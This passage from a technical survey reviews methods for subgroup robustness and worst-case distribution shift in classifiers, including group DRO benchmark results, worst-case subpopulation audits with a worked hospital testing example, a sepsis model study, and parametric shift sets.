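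Under these conditions, existing methods consistently improved on ERM where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They made little difference for attribute imbalance, and often did slightly worse than ERM when attributes were missing from training. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which one class is much rarer, class-based group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 41.7% to 74.7%. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.1%. MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so balancing them leaves the training data nearly unchanged.

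Yang and colleagues tested which part of the network matters by balancing the data separately for the earlier layers, which extract the features, and for the final classifier. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

| Main type of shift | Balancing for the earlier layers | Balancing for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
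| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two types, ERM had already learned useful features but combined them badly. For attribute imbalance, better features helped slightly. Neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes, though the Living-17 part of that evidence is weak because the models were poor to begin with. ERM's average accuracy on the unseen classes was only 28.2%, less than half of what Santurkar and colleagues reached on the same dataset.

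### The results with known attributes

An appendix to the benchmark gives results when the attributes are known, the setting group DRO was designed for. Yang and colleagues chose these models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures show the best each method could do, and a developer should expect somewhat worse results.

For three of the 12 datasets, the figures in the appendix's summary don't match the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. On CXRMultisite, a pneumonia dataset, ERM misclassified every patient in one group, but the summary lists ERM at 50.1%. The printed averages of 62.0% for ERM, 69.6% for group DRO and 70.8% for reweighting therefore mix different measures. The last column below instead averages the worst-group accuracies from the detailed results.

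| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Clinical notes | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 50.2% | 18.7% | 50.8% |
| Equal sampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 75.3% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Weighting by group size | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 63.9% |
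| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 57.2% |

Group DRO has the highest average of these five methods, but only by 0.4 points. Without the clinical notes, weighting by group size comes first, with 63.8% against 63.1%. All four alternatives to ERM score well above it, so using the group labels at all matters more than how the method uses them.

Group DRO's clearest advantage is again on MultiNLI. It also beat ERM by 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset whose main problem is attribute imbalance. The weak results for attribute imbalance in the main table are therefore partly due to withholding the attributes. Yang and colleagues still found only small improvements for this type of shift across all the algorithms.

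Group DRO hasn't shown a clear lead in later comparisons either, such as those of Jeong and colleagues and Shen and colleagues (2026). The choice of groups made a larger difference in Alloula and colleagues' 2025 experiments, so a developer with limited time will probably gain more by improving the groups than by trying another training method.

A better pretrained network can also help as much as a group method. Yang and colleagues trained the same vision transformer with ERM on Waterbirds, starting from three sets of pretrained weights. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. On CheXpert, the same change in pretraining raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.4% to 48.7%, well short of what class balancing achieved.

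### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers of an ordinary ERM model and refits only the last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes little compute because the earlier layers need to process each held-out example only once.

It had the best results on Waterbirds and CelebA in the table above, but failed on the clinical notes, where the network is small and takes word frequencies as input. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, and average accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. The model still ranked patients by risk almost as well as the others did, with an AUC of 84.5%, so the problem was mainly its decision threshold.

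The method also did well in the main table, where it could balance only the classes. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.0%, compared with 69.1% for ERM. But the standard Waterbirds validation set is already balanced across backgrounds, so a last layer retrained on it learns from data in which the background doesn't predict the bird, even if the developer has no background labels.

A related method in the benchmark retrains the classifier on class-balanced training data, where the background still predicts the bird. It reached only 76.3% on Waterbirds. Over the other eight datasets whose summary figures match the detailed results in the appendix, it averaged 67.5% in the main table, compared with 67.3% for retraining on validation data. The advantage of retraining on validation data therefore came mostly from Waterbirds, and practitioners whose validation data have the same skew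 as their training data shouldn't expect it.

### Decision trees on tabular data

Most of these comparisons use neural networks. On tabular data, such as census or credit records, ensembles of decision trees are often more accurate, but earlier work on robust training seldom included them. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The tree methods included random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting that adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. Group DRO and the other robust methods trained neural networks.

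The tree models, which had no robustness objective, matched or exceeded the robust and fairness methods on worst-group accuracy. Another method had a higher best score than the tree models on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO overall and on the worst group.

Trees also took much less computing time. On a dataset of 499,350 people, about 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of a robust method based on an f-divergence took 58 days of GPU time. Each XGBoost model therefore took about seven seconds, compared with about 26 minutes for each run of the robust method. Trying more configurations gave XGBoost more chances of a lucky score, but luck should matter little on a dataset this large. It could matter more on the German Credit data, which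 cover only 1,000 people.

The groups in this study were based on two attributes, usually race and sex, and not on the label. With these groups, overall and worst-group accuracy tended to rise together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across models and datasets. The two accuracies often don't rise together when groups include the label. For example, a model that predicts income can have good accuracy for every combination of race and sex and still misclassify most of the high earners in one of them. The study doesn't show how well trees would do on groups that include the label.

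The comparison by Gardner and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from that of the objective, because standard tree methods don't work with the robust losses and they never compared a tree with and without group DRO. They think the trees' good worst-group accuracy probably follows from their good overall accuracy. For tabular data, a neural network trained by ERM may therefore be too weak to serve as the only baseline for group DRO.

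### Choosing a model without group labels

Like JTT, many methods that need no group labels for training still use them to choose settings. Idrissi and colleagues found in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022) that choosing settings by average validation accuracy could lower worst-group accuracy by over 20%.

Yang and colleagues looked for a better criterion that needs only class labels. For each model, they used a validation measure to choose the stopping point. They then compared the test worst-group accuracy at that point with the accuracy at the best stopping point, which can be identified only from the test results. The table gives the average number of points lost.

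| Validation measure | Six main datasets | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works well when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class. On CheXpert it lost 0.4 points, compared with 30.9 for overall accuracy. It doesn't reveal a shortcut that works equally well for every class. On Waterbirds data with the training proportions, the background rule is right for 95% of each class, so this criterion would rank it above the bird model, which is right for 90%. The loss on Waterbirds in the benchmark was only 0.8 points, but the validation set there is balanced, so the background rule scores poorly on it.

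The largest loss, 6.9 points, was on CXRMultisite, a dataset built so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from another. A model that recognises only the hospital is right for 90% of each class and wrong for the remaining 10%, who make up the minority groups. One method in the benchmark came close to this, with 90.0% accuracy averaged over the two classes and 0.5% on the worst group. A few hundred validation examples with group labels would reveal this failure.

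A robust loss cannot replace these labels when choosing models. Gardner and colleagues found that some robust methods had much lower worst-group accuracy when they chose models by CVaR rather than by overall accuracy. XGBoost did about equally well either way.

### Better worst-group accuracy with lower precision

Yang and colleagues also compared worst-group accuracy with other measures. A class's *precision* is the fraction of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class, which the researchers call a fundamental trade-off.

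In the clinical notes example, the model predicts which hospital patients will die, and each group combines an outcome (died or survived) with a gender.

| Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 18.7% | 72.6% |
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 76.1% |
| Precision on the worst class | 63.1% | 25.7% |
| AUC | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Calibration error | 2.1% | 22.2% |

(Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.)

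Worst-group accuracy rose by 54 points, but the AUC hardly changed, so group DRO was no better at telling which patients were at higher risk. It mainly flagged more patients. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die. A model flags 20 of these and 12 survivors, so its precision is 62.5% and its accuracy on the patients who die is 20%. Lowering the threshold until the model flags 75 of those who die and 225 survivors raises its accuracy on the patients who die to 75% and reduces its precision to 25%, with no new training. These figures are invented but close to the real ones. The model raises about four more false alarms for each additional death it predicts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what doctors do with the warning.

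On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and precision on the worst class from 60.7% to 70.9%. The AUC also rose, from 91.0% to 95.5%, because the model had become better at separating waterbirds from landbirds. This shows that the trade-off is not universal. A comparison should include an ERM model with an adjusted threshold, since adjusting the threshold may produce the same improvement without group DRO.

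### Gains for one group and losses for others

Raising the worst group's accuracy can also lower accuracy in other groups, because group DRO's objective does not count any loss of accuracy in a group that remains above the worst. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 41 points and average accuracy fell by two. Blond men, the worst group under ERM, make up only about 85 of every 10,000 pictures. ERM classifies about 41 of the 85 correctly and group DRO at least 76, a gain of 35 or more. Because the total number of errors still rises by 200, the other groups must account for at least 235 extra errors, nearly seven for each additional blond man classified correctly.

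That may still be a good trade if blond men will be more common when the model is used. Assuming they are still the worst group under group DRO and accuracy within each group stays the same, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once blond men make up more than about 5.5% of the pictures. Below that share, it has to be justified by fairness to blond men or by the harm particular errors cause.

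The weighting of groups in the test set can hide a loss in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average by the training proportions and found that group DRO lowered it from 97.0% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues did not reweight the balanced test set and found that group DRO raised the average from 84.1% to 88.8%. Both results are correct, but only the weighted average shows how accuracy changes when the population stays the same as in training.

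### What a report should contain

A report of results should give the accuracy and number of test examples for every group, with intervals, and the spread over several training runs. If it compares two models on the same test set, it should also give the number of examples in each group that each model gets right and the other gets wrong. These counts show whether a gain could be due to chance and which groups lost accuracy. If the report gives an average, it should state the group proportions used to compute it.

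The baselines should include ERM and training with balanced groups, each with as many trials as the new method. If the data are tabular, they should also include boosted trees. The report should state which group labels each method used for training and for choosing settings, and whether the validation data were more balanced than the training data. If one method also trains on validation examples, that option should be available for the others.

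If a classifier's output leads to a decision, its developer should also report the precision, AUC and calibration error, along with the threshold and how they chose it. A hospital could then work out how many false alarms to expect among its own patients, whose death rate may differ from that in the test set.

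## Finding the worst-case shift in features that can change

A table of accuracies by group covers only the groups that someone thought to list. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the subgroup analyses in marketing applications for such devices also generally require prior knowledge of which subgroups matter. A reviewer can instead search the test data for the kind of population on which the finished model does worst.

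Subbaswamy and colleagues designed such a search in 2021 for a reviewer who has one model and one test dataset. The reviewer makes three choices:

- the *immutable variables* Z, whose distribution must stay as it is in the data
- the *mutable variables* W, whose distribution may change among people with the same values of Z
- the share s of the population to keep

The method then looks for the subpopulation of share s with the highest average loss, considering only those in which Z has the same distribution as in the full dataset. A model that does well even on this subpopulation is robust to shifts of that kind and size. If it does badly, developers can use the subpopulation's make-up to guide further development or to warn users.

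An audit needs much less computation than training against the same adversary. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, point out that one earlier training method has to solve a problem with n² variables for n examples at every step, or 100 million for 10,000 patients. An audit also works on any model, however it was trained.

The reviewer doesn't have to divide the population into groups. Age can stay a continuous variable, and the search covers intersections of variables automatically. In an example from Li and colleagues, the error of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied much more by age and race together than by either alone. But the reviewer still has to choose the variables, and a variable missing from both W and Z can't help define the worst subpopulation.

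Immutable variables let the reviewer test for a narrower shift, such as another hospital ordering blood tests differently. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all of a diagnostic model's input features shift, the worst-case 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full dataset. When they let only the ordering of tests shift, the age distribution matched that of the full dataset.

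### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and a model predicts which of them have a disease:

| Patients | Number | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 0.30 |
| Healthy, untested | 810 | 0.02 |
| Sick, tested | 80 | 0.20 |
| Sick, untested | 20 | 0.90 |

The average loss is 0.077. The reviewer wants to know how much higher it could go if doctors changed whom they test, so we treat disease status as immutable and testing as mutable. With s = 0.5, the search must keep 450 of the 900 healthy patients and 50 of the 100 sick ones.

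Among healthy patients, the worst choice is all 90 tested patients and 360 untested ones, with an average loss of 0.076. Among sick patients, it is all 20 untested patients and 30 tested ones, with an average loss of 0.48. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.076 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.116. In this subpopulation, the share of patients tested rises from 10% to 20% among the healthy and falls from 80% to 60% among the sick.

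If the reviewer holds nothing fixed, the search can keep any 500 patients. It keeps all 100 sick patients, the 90 healthy ones with tests and 310 healthy ones without, which gives a loss of 0.134. But sick patients now make up 20% of the population instead of 10%. Doubling their share without changing anyone's chance of a test would raise the loss to 0.106, which accounts for about half of the increase. The 0.134 loss therefore combines the effect of a new testing policy with that of a sicker population.

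The difference between the two searches depends on s:

| Share s | Loss with disease status fixed | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Loss with nothing fixed | Sick share with nothing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 10% | 80% | 0.077 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 20% | 60% | 0.134 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.234 | 50% | 0% | 0.306 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 100% | 0% | 0.420 | 20% |

With disease status fixed, the loss never exceeds 0.360, because no testing policy is worse for this model than testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a related approach to training, which assumes a known causal graph and lets the mechanisms behind the mutable variables change arbitrarily. In this example, an adversary with that freedom would reach 0.360 straight away, whereas s lets the reviewer consider milder changes.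 (How small s should be is a separate question.)

Treating the four kinds of patient as predefined groups would give a worst-group loss of 0.90, the loss in a population made up entirely of sick patients without tests. This correctly bounds the loss for any mixture of the groups, but it doesn't measure the effect of testing policy at a hospital where 90% of patients are healthy.

The search also can't pick out individual patients whom the model happened to misclassify, because it uses only the average loss for each combination of W and Z. It treats all healthy patients with tests the same. If the losses in the example are error rates, an adversary that could choose individuals would keep all 77 misclassified patients and reach an error of 15.4% at s = 0.5, even if testing had nothing to do with the mistakes.

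### The formal problem and its dual

Let V stand for all the variables that are in neither W nor Z. The distribution of the data is then

P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

The shift replaces the middle factor with a new distribution Q(W | Z) and leaves the other two alone. Let μ(W, Z) be the model's average loss among people with given values of W and Z, and let h(W, Z) be the fraction of those people whom the search keeps. The worst-case loss is

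R_s = max over h of (1/s) × average of h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)

where h lies between 0 and 1, and its average among people with any given value of Z must equal s. That last condition keeps the distribution of Z fixed. In the example, h is 1 for healthy patients with tests, 4/9 for healthy patients without, 3/8 for sick patients with tests and 1 for sick patients without.

No value of W may become more than 1/s times as common among people with the same Z. At s = 0.5, for example, no kind of patient can have more than twice its original weight.

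Searching over every possible h would be impractical with continuous variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues use an equivalent problem, called the *dual*, that searches for a threshold η(Z) instead:

R_s = min over η of the average of [η(Z) + (1/s) max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)]

For a given threshold, the adversary does best by keeping everyone whose average loss is above it and dropping everyone below. The original problem is linear in h, so the maximum and the minimum are equal. The formula resembles the one for CVaR, but it uses average losses instead of individual ones and allows a separate threshold for each value of Z.

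The best threshold is a *conditional quantile*, the level of μ that separates the worst share s of people with a given Z from the rest. At s = 0.5, this is the median, which is 0.02 for healthy patients and 0.20 for sick ones. The formula then gives 0.02 + 2 × 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.076 for the healthy and 0.20 + 2 × 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.48 for the sick, which match the earlier figures. If the reviewer fixes nothing, there is only one threshold, and R_s is the CVaR of the average losses.

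### Estimating the worst case

In practice, the reviewer observes each patient's loss but not the average loss μ, and has to estimate both μ and the thresholds. The method does this in five steps:

1. Divide the test data into K parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the others, train a regression model to predict the loss from W and Z. Its prediction is μ̂.
3. On the same data, use quantile regression to predict the threshold η̂ from Z.
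4. Apply both models to the part set aside, and select each patient whose μ̂ is above η̂.
5. Repeat this for every part, then average the following quantity over all patients:

η̂ + (1/s) max(μ̂ − η̂, 0) + (1/s) × (actual loss − μ̂, for selected patients only)

Setting aside part of the data each time, known as *cross-fitting*, prevents a patient's own loss from influencing the prediction for that patient. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorise chance mistakes, which would then look like a high-loss subpopulation.

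The last term corrects errors in μ̂. Suppose the regression model predicts a loss of 0.70 for sick patients without tests, when their actual loss is 0.90. The first two terms then give 0.40 for sick patients instead of 0.48. Patients without tests make up a fifth of the sick, and all of them are among the selected patients. Their actual loss exceeds the prediction by 0.20, so the correction adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.48.

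This kind of correction comes from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which shows how to build estimates that have *Neyman orthogonality*, meaning that small errors in the intermediate models have no first-order effect on the final estimate. Without this property, flexible models such as neural networks could bias the result because they converge slowly and need regularisation.

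Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, just as if μ and η were known, and that it has an approximately normal distribution. The standard deviation of the quantity in step 5, divided by √N, therefore gives a standard error and a confidence interval. The proof requires that

- the loss has a finite moment of some order above two
- μ̂ and η̂ approach the true values, with maximum errors that shrink faster than N^(−1/3)
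- among people with the same Z, the average losses have a positive density at the threshold

If μ̂ or η̂ doesn't converge to its true value, the estimate doesn't either. If they converge too slowly, the estimate may still converge to the true value, but its confidence interval may not contain that value as often as it should, even in large samples.

A rough calculation shows why the intermediate models can be less accurate than the final estimate. If μ̂ is wrong by at most δ, only people whose average loss is within about δ of the threshold can be placed on the wrong side of it. Each such mistake changes the result by about δ or less, so the total error is of order δ². With 10,000 patients and δ = N^(−1/3), δ is 0.046 and δ² is 0.002, well below 1/√N, which is 0.01.

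Li and colleagues dispute the proof. They argue that the 2021 estimator isn't debiased, because it treats the threshold as an extra unknown without correcting for errors in it. They developed their own estimator for the case where nothing is fixed, which recalculates the threshold on the held-out data instead of using an earlier estimate.

The objection doesn't appear to hold. The true threshold minimises the dual formula, and a small step away from a smooth minimum hardly changes the value. Raising the threshold η slightly adds the increase for everyone and subtracts 1/s times the increase for the share s above the threshold, so the two effects cancel. Both papers also give the same formula for the estimator's limiting variance when nothing is fixed. Li and colleagues are right to question one step of the proof, which cites a theorem on optimisation for an expression that contains no optimisation,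 but the cancellation doesn't depend on that theorem.

The argument requires a smooth minimum, which doesn't exist when W takes only a few values, such as tested or untested. In the example, raising the threshold for sick patients from 0.20 to 0.30 raises their estimated worst-case loss from 0.48 to 0.54. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by adding random noise between 0 and ε to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case loss by at most ε.

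However, the minimum is then smooth only over a range about as wide as the noise. In their study, ε was 0.00001 and errors in the threshold were probably much larger, so the theorem gives little assurance for a sample of that size. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), which smooths a different worst-case measure, also notes that the remaining error can depend on the amount of smoothing. If the average losses are right, any threshold gives a value at least as high as the true worst case, so a wrong threshold errs on the side of caution.

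### Why small shares are difficult

The estimate becomes less reliable as s falls, for two reasons. First, it depends on fewer patients. At s = 0.05, the worst subpopulation in a dataset of 10,000 patients has about 500. If the model's accuracy on them is 80%, the standard error is at least about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the same accuracy on the full dataset.

Second, regularisation can smooth away a small region of high loss. If smoothing pulls the predicted loss of a rare, badly served subpopulation below the threshold, the search leaves those patients out, and the correction in step 5 doesn't restore their loss because it applies only to selected patients. A low worst-case loss at a small s is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

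Li and colleagues' guarantees for finite samples show a similar dependence. Their bounds divide every source of error by s, including any error that arises because the regression model can't represent the true average losses. One version of the bound doesn't grow with the number of attributes and depends instead on how well the regression model predicts losses on new data. A reviewer could therefore let W be something as complex as an image or a written description, provided a model can predict the losses from it.

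### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 visits to the emergency department of one hospital, A, over four years. They held out 10,000 patients for the audit and trained the models on the rest, using 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. A second hospital in the same network, B, provided an independent check:

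| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 278,947 | 96,574 |
| Patients with sepsis | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Patients with a lactate test | 11% | 23% |
| Patients with a white blood cell count | 73% | 72% |
| Female patients | 42% | 39% |

The main difference is that doctors at B ordered lactate tests about twice as often. The researchers therefore made test orders mutable and kept disease status and demographics fixed. They used the 0-1 loss, divided the audit data into ten parts, and estimated the model's worst-case accuracy at A for a range of values of s.

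At s = 0.39, the worst subpopulation at A had the same testing rate as B, 23%. The model's actual accuracy at B was roughly equal to the estimated worst-case accuracy at that share and well inside the 95% confidence interval. The audit used no data from B except the testing rate used to choose s.

This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two similar hospitals. The method also doesn't predict equal accuracies, because even if only the ordering of tests had changed, accuracy at B could have been much higher than the worst case for a shift of that size, though no lower. Sepsis was also more common at B, a kind of change the audit had excluded, and this could have lowered accuracy there by up to about 0.7 points if the model missed most cases.

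Differences between hospitals are often much broader. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive care datasets in pairs. In each pair, 18 to 29 of 48 measured variables differed significantly on all four summary statistics tested. An audit that lets only test orders change would miss most of these differences.

The study also compared two random forests, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on weighted data. The weight for each patient was the inverse of the probability of that patient's test orders, given disease status and demographics, so that tests in the weighted data were roughly unrelated to either. The model trained on weighted data had higher worst-case accuracy. The difference grew as s fell and was statistically significant at s = 0.1 and below. Each model was judged on its own worst subpopulation, so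 the two accuracies come from different patients. At s = 0.1, each subpopulation has about 1,000 patients, of whom only about 21 have sepsis.

Accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare disease. A rule that never diagnoses sepsis would be right for 97.9% of the patients at A. Because the audit holds disease status fixed, that figure would be the same at every value of s, and the rule would look stable. The same problem affects the study's finding that the ordinary model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on all of the model's own worst subpopulations. A loss that counts a missed case more heavily than a false alarm would make both comparisons more useful.

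The most practical finding was that, in the worst subpopulations, the correlation between having sepsis and being tested fell as s fell. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the testing rate lowered its accuracy only slightly. A developer could warn hospitals of this, since hospitals know their own testing policies.

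### When the shift represents a change of policy

The worst-case loss is the loss on a subpopulation of existing patients. It also predicts what the loss would be if doctors changed their testing policy, but only if Z includes enough of their reasons for testing.

Suppose doctors tested the healthy patients who had a fever, and the fever, not the test, raised their loss to 0.30. The audit in the example assumes that if testing among healthy patients rises from 10% to 20%, all the tested patients will have a loss of 0.30, so the average for the healthy will rise from 0.048 to 0.076. But the newly tested patients have no fever, so their loss stays at 0.02 and the average stays at 0.048. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by adding fever to Z, provided the data include some untested patients with a fever and some tested patients without a fever.

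Subbaswamy and colleagues state the condition in terms of a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If there are no unrecorded common causes and W is a single variable, it is enough for Z to contain every variable that W affects neither directly nor indirectly. A shift in P(W | Z) is then equivalent to a change in how W is generated. If there are unrecorded common causes, Z must contain the direct causes of W, the variables connected to W through chains of these unrecorded causes, and the direct causes of those variables.

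In the sepsis study, Z contained only disease status and demographics. The causal reading therefore assumes that a patient's temperature and heart rate don't influence whether doctors order tests, which is doubtful in an emergency department. The estimated accuracy still describes real patients at hospital A, but accuracy under a new ordering policy may differ.

No choice of Z makes up for situations missing from the data. If every patient with a certain condition had a test, the data can't show how well the model performs when such patients go untested.

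### Later uses

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the search to find subgroups that a person can name. Its procedure, AFISP, first finds the worst subpopulation without holding any variables fixed, then trains a classifier made of simple rules to tell its members from everyone else. Each rule, such as "has anaemia and a lung disease", describes a candidate subgroup.

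An audit with AFISP used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, mostly other illnesses, to examine a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. From the worst 10%, AFISP extracted 13 subgroups with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.93. The lowest AUC was for the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups combined two features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from the subgroup with the lowest AUC raised the AUC for that subgroup and overall.

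An exhaustive search of the 34,716 subgroups defined by one or two features flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP found. In simulations with one planted subgroup, the exhaustive search found it about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%, a difference that could be due to chance over 50 trials. AFISP was much faster with many features, and its shorter list is easier to review. But AFISP found and measured the subgroups on the same patients, which tends to exaggerate how badly the model does on those subgroups.

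The worst subpopulation also depends on how the reviewer measures harm. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, consider models that help allocate a scarce resource. If a hospital has ten beds, an error about one patient matters only if it changes who gets a bed, and that depends on who else is waiting. On real data, they found that the worst shift by one measure often differed greatly from the worst shift by another. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) also considers changes in testing policy, but limits them by the policy's parameters instead of by a share of patients.

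Once a model is in use and the reviewer has labelled data from the new population, the reviewer can study the actual shift instead of a hypothetical one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides an observed drop in average performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a changed relationship between inputs and labels. The subgroup tests in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* check separately whether each type of change has raised any subgroup's loss by more than the reviewer will tolerate.

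If the first round of tests finds a drop in performance, a second round checks whether a change in just a few variables could account for it. Each set of variables remains a possible explanation unless the tests reject it. With little data, the tests reject few sets, so those left may include many variables that had nothing to do with the drop, and someone who knows the hospital has to check them.

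## Deciding how large a shift is plausible

In the patient-testing example, the worst case at s = 0.1 is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, a policy no real hospital would adopt. It raises the average loss from 0.077 to 0.360.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) makes this a general objection to measuring shifts by share. A share that sounds moderate can allow an absurd policy, and a reviewer can't tell this from the number alone. In the paper's example, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The worst-case 20% again consists of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not.

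The arithmetic shows when this happens. If a fraction p of the patients with a given disease status have a test, the testing rate in a subpopulation of share s can lie anywhere between

max(0, (p − 1 + s)/s) and min(1, p/s)

The rate can reach 100% once s is no larger than p, because the selected share can then consist entirely of patients with tests. It can reach zero once s is no larger than 1 − p. In Thams and colleagues' example, both extremes become possible at about s = 0.27. (The overview of their appendix gives the condition as α < 0.27, but the derivation and the main text give 1 − α < 0.27, where 1 − α is s. The overview's version would mean s > 0.73, yet at s = 0.8 the testing rate among the sick can't fall below 66%.) In the earlier hospital, 10% of healthy patients have a test and 20% of sick patients don't, so the full reversal becomes possible only at s = 0.1.

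A larger s makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction. In both examples, the search raises testing among the healthy and lowers it among the sick at every s below 1. A hospital with a bigger laboratory budget would probably test more of both groups.

The objection matters mainly when a model fails the audit, because the reviewer then doesn't know whether a realistic policy would cause similar harm. A model that does well even under an absurd policy will do at least as well under any milder policy the audit covers.

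### Changing the policy through a few parameters

Thams and colleagues replace the share with an explicit description of how the policy changes. If doctors test a fraction p of some kind of patient, the odds of a test are p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the log-odds are η(Z), where Z contains the variables that influence testing, such as age and disease status. The new policy has log-odds

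η(Z) + δ

A positive δ means more testing, and increasing δ by 1 multiplies everyone's odds of being tested by about 2.7. The original policy η can be as complicated as necessary, since only the change has to take a simple form.

The next table applies this to the earlier hospital example, assuming that the average loss for each of the four kinds of patient stays the same. The last column is an approximation, explained below.

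| Change δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Average loss | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5% | 35% | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| −1 | 3.9% | 60% | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 23% | 92% | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 45% | 97% | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.5% | 0.255 | 0.322 |

Both testing rates now rise or fall together, so no value of δ reverses their order. If the reviewer expects δ to stay between −1 and 1, the highest loss is 0.102. The reviewer can also allow separate changes for sick and healthy patients, let the change depend on age, or shift several distributions at once, such as testing policy and the average age of patients.

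### Estimating the loss after a shift

Reweighting the existing patients gives the loss under a new policy without new data. Each patient's weight is the new probability of their test status divided by the old probability. At δ = 1, a healthy patient with a test has a weight of 23.2/10 = 2.3, and a healthy patient without one has a weight of 0.85.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few patients have very large weights. For a yes-or-no variable, the weight can't exceed one divided by the old probability, but for a continuous variable such as age there may be no limit. Thams and colleagues work out a simple case in which the mean of a normally distributed variable shifts. Reweighting has over ten times the variance of their alternative when the mean shifts by two standard deviations, and over 800 times when it shifts by three.

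Searching for the worst shift makes this even harder. The reweighted loss can have several peaks, so an optimiser may stop at one that isn't the highest. It also tends to choose shifts whose loss has been overestimated.

The alternative approximates the loss near the original distribution by a quadratic:

loss after the shift ≈ original loss + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

With several parameters, δ is a list of numbers, g contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0, and H contains its curvatures. We can estimate g and H from the original data without large weights. For a uniform change in testing, g is the covariance between the loss and test status (1 if tested, 0 if not) among patients with the same Z, averaged over patients. H is the corresponding covariance between the loss and the squared difference between a patient's test status and their probability of a test.

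For the example, this gives 0.0772 + 0.0115δ + 0.0124δ². In the table, this approximation is accurate to about 0.002 at δ = −1 and 1, but is too high by 0.067 at δ = 4. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on the squared size of the shift and on how much the relevant covariance changes as the shift grows from zero to its full size.

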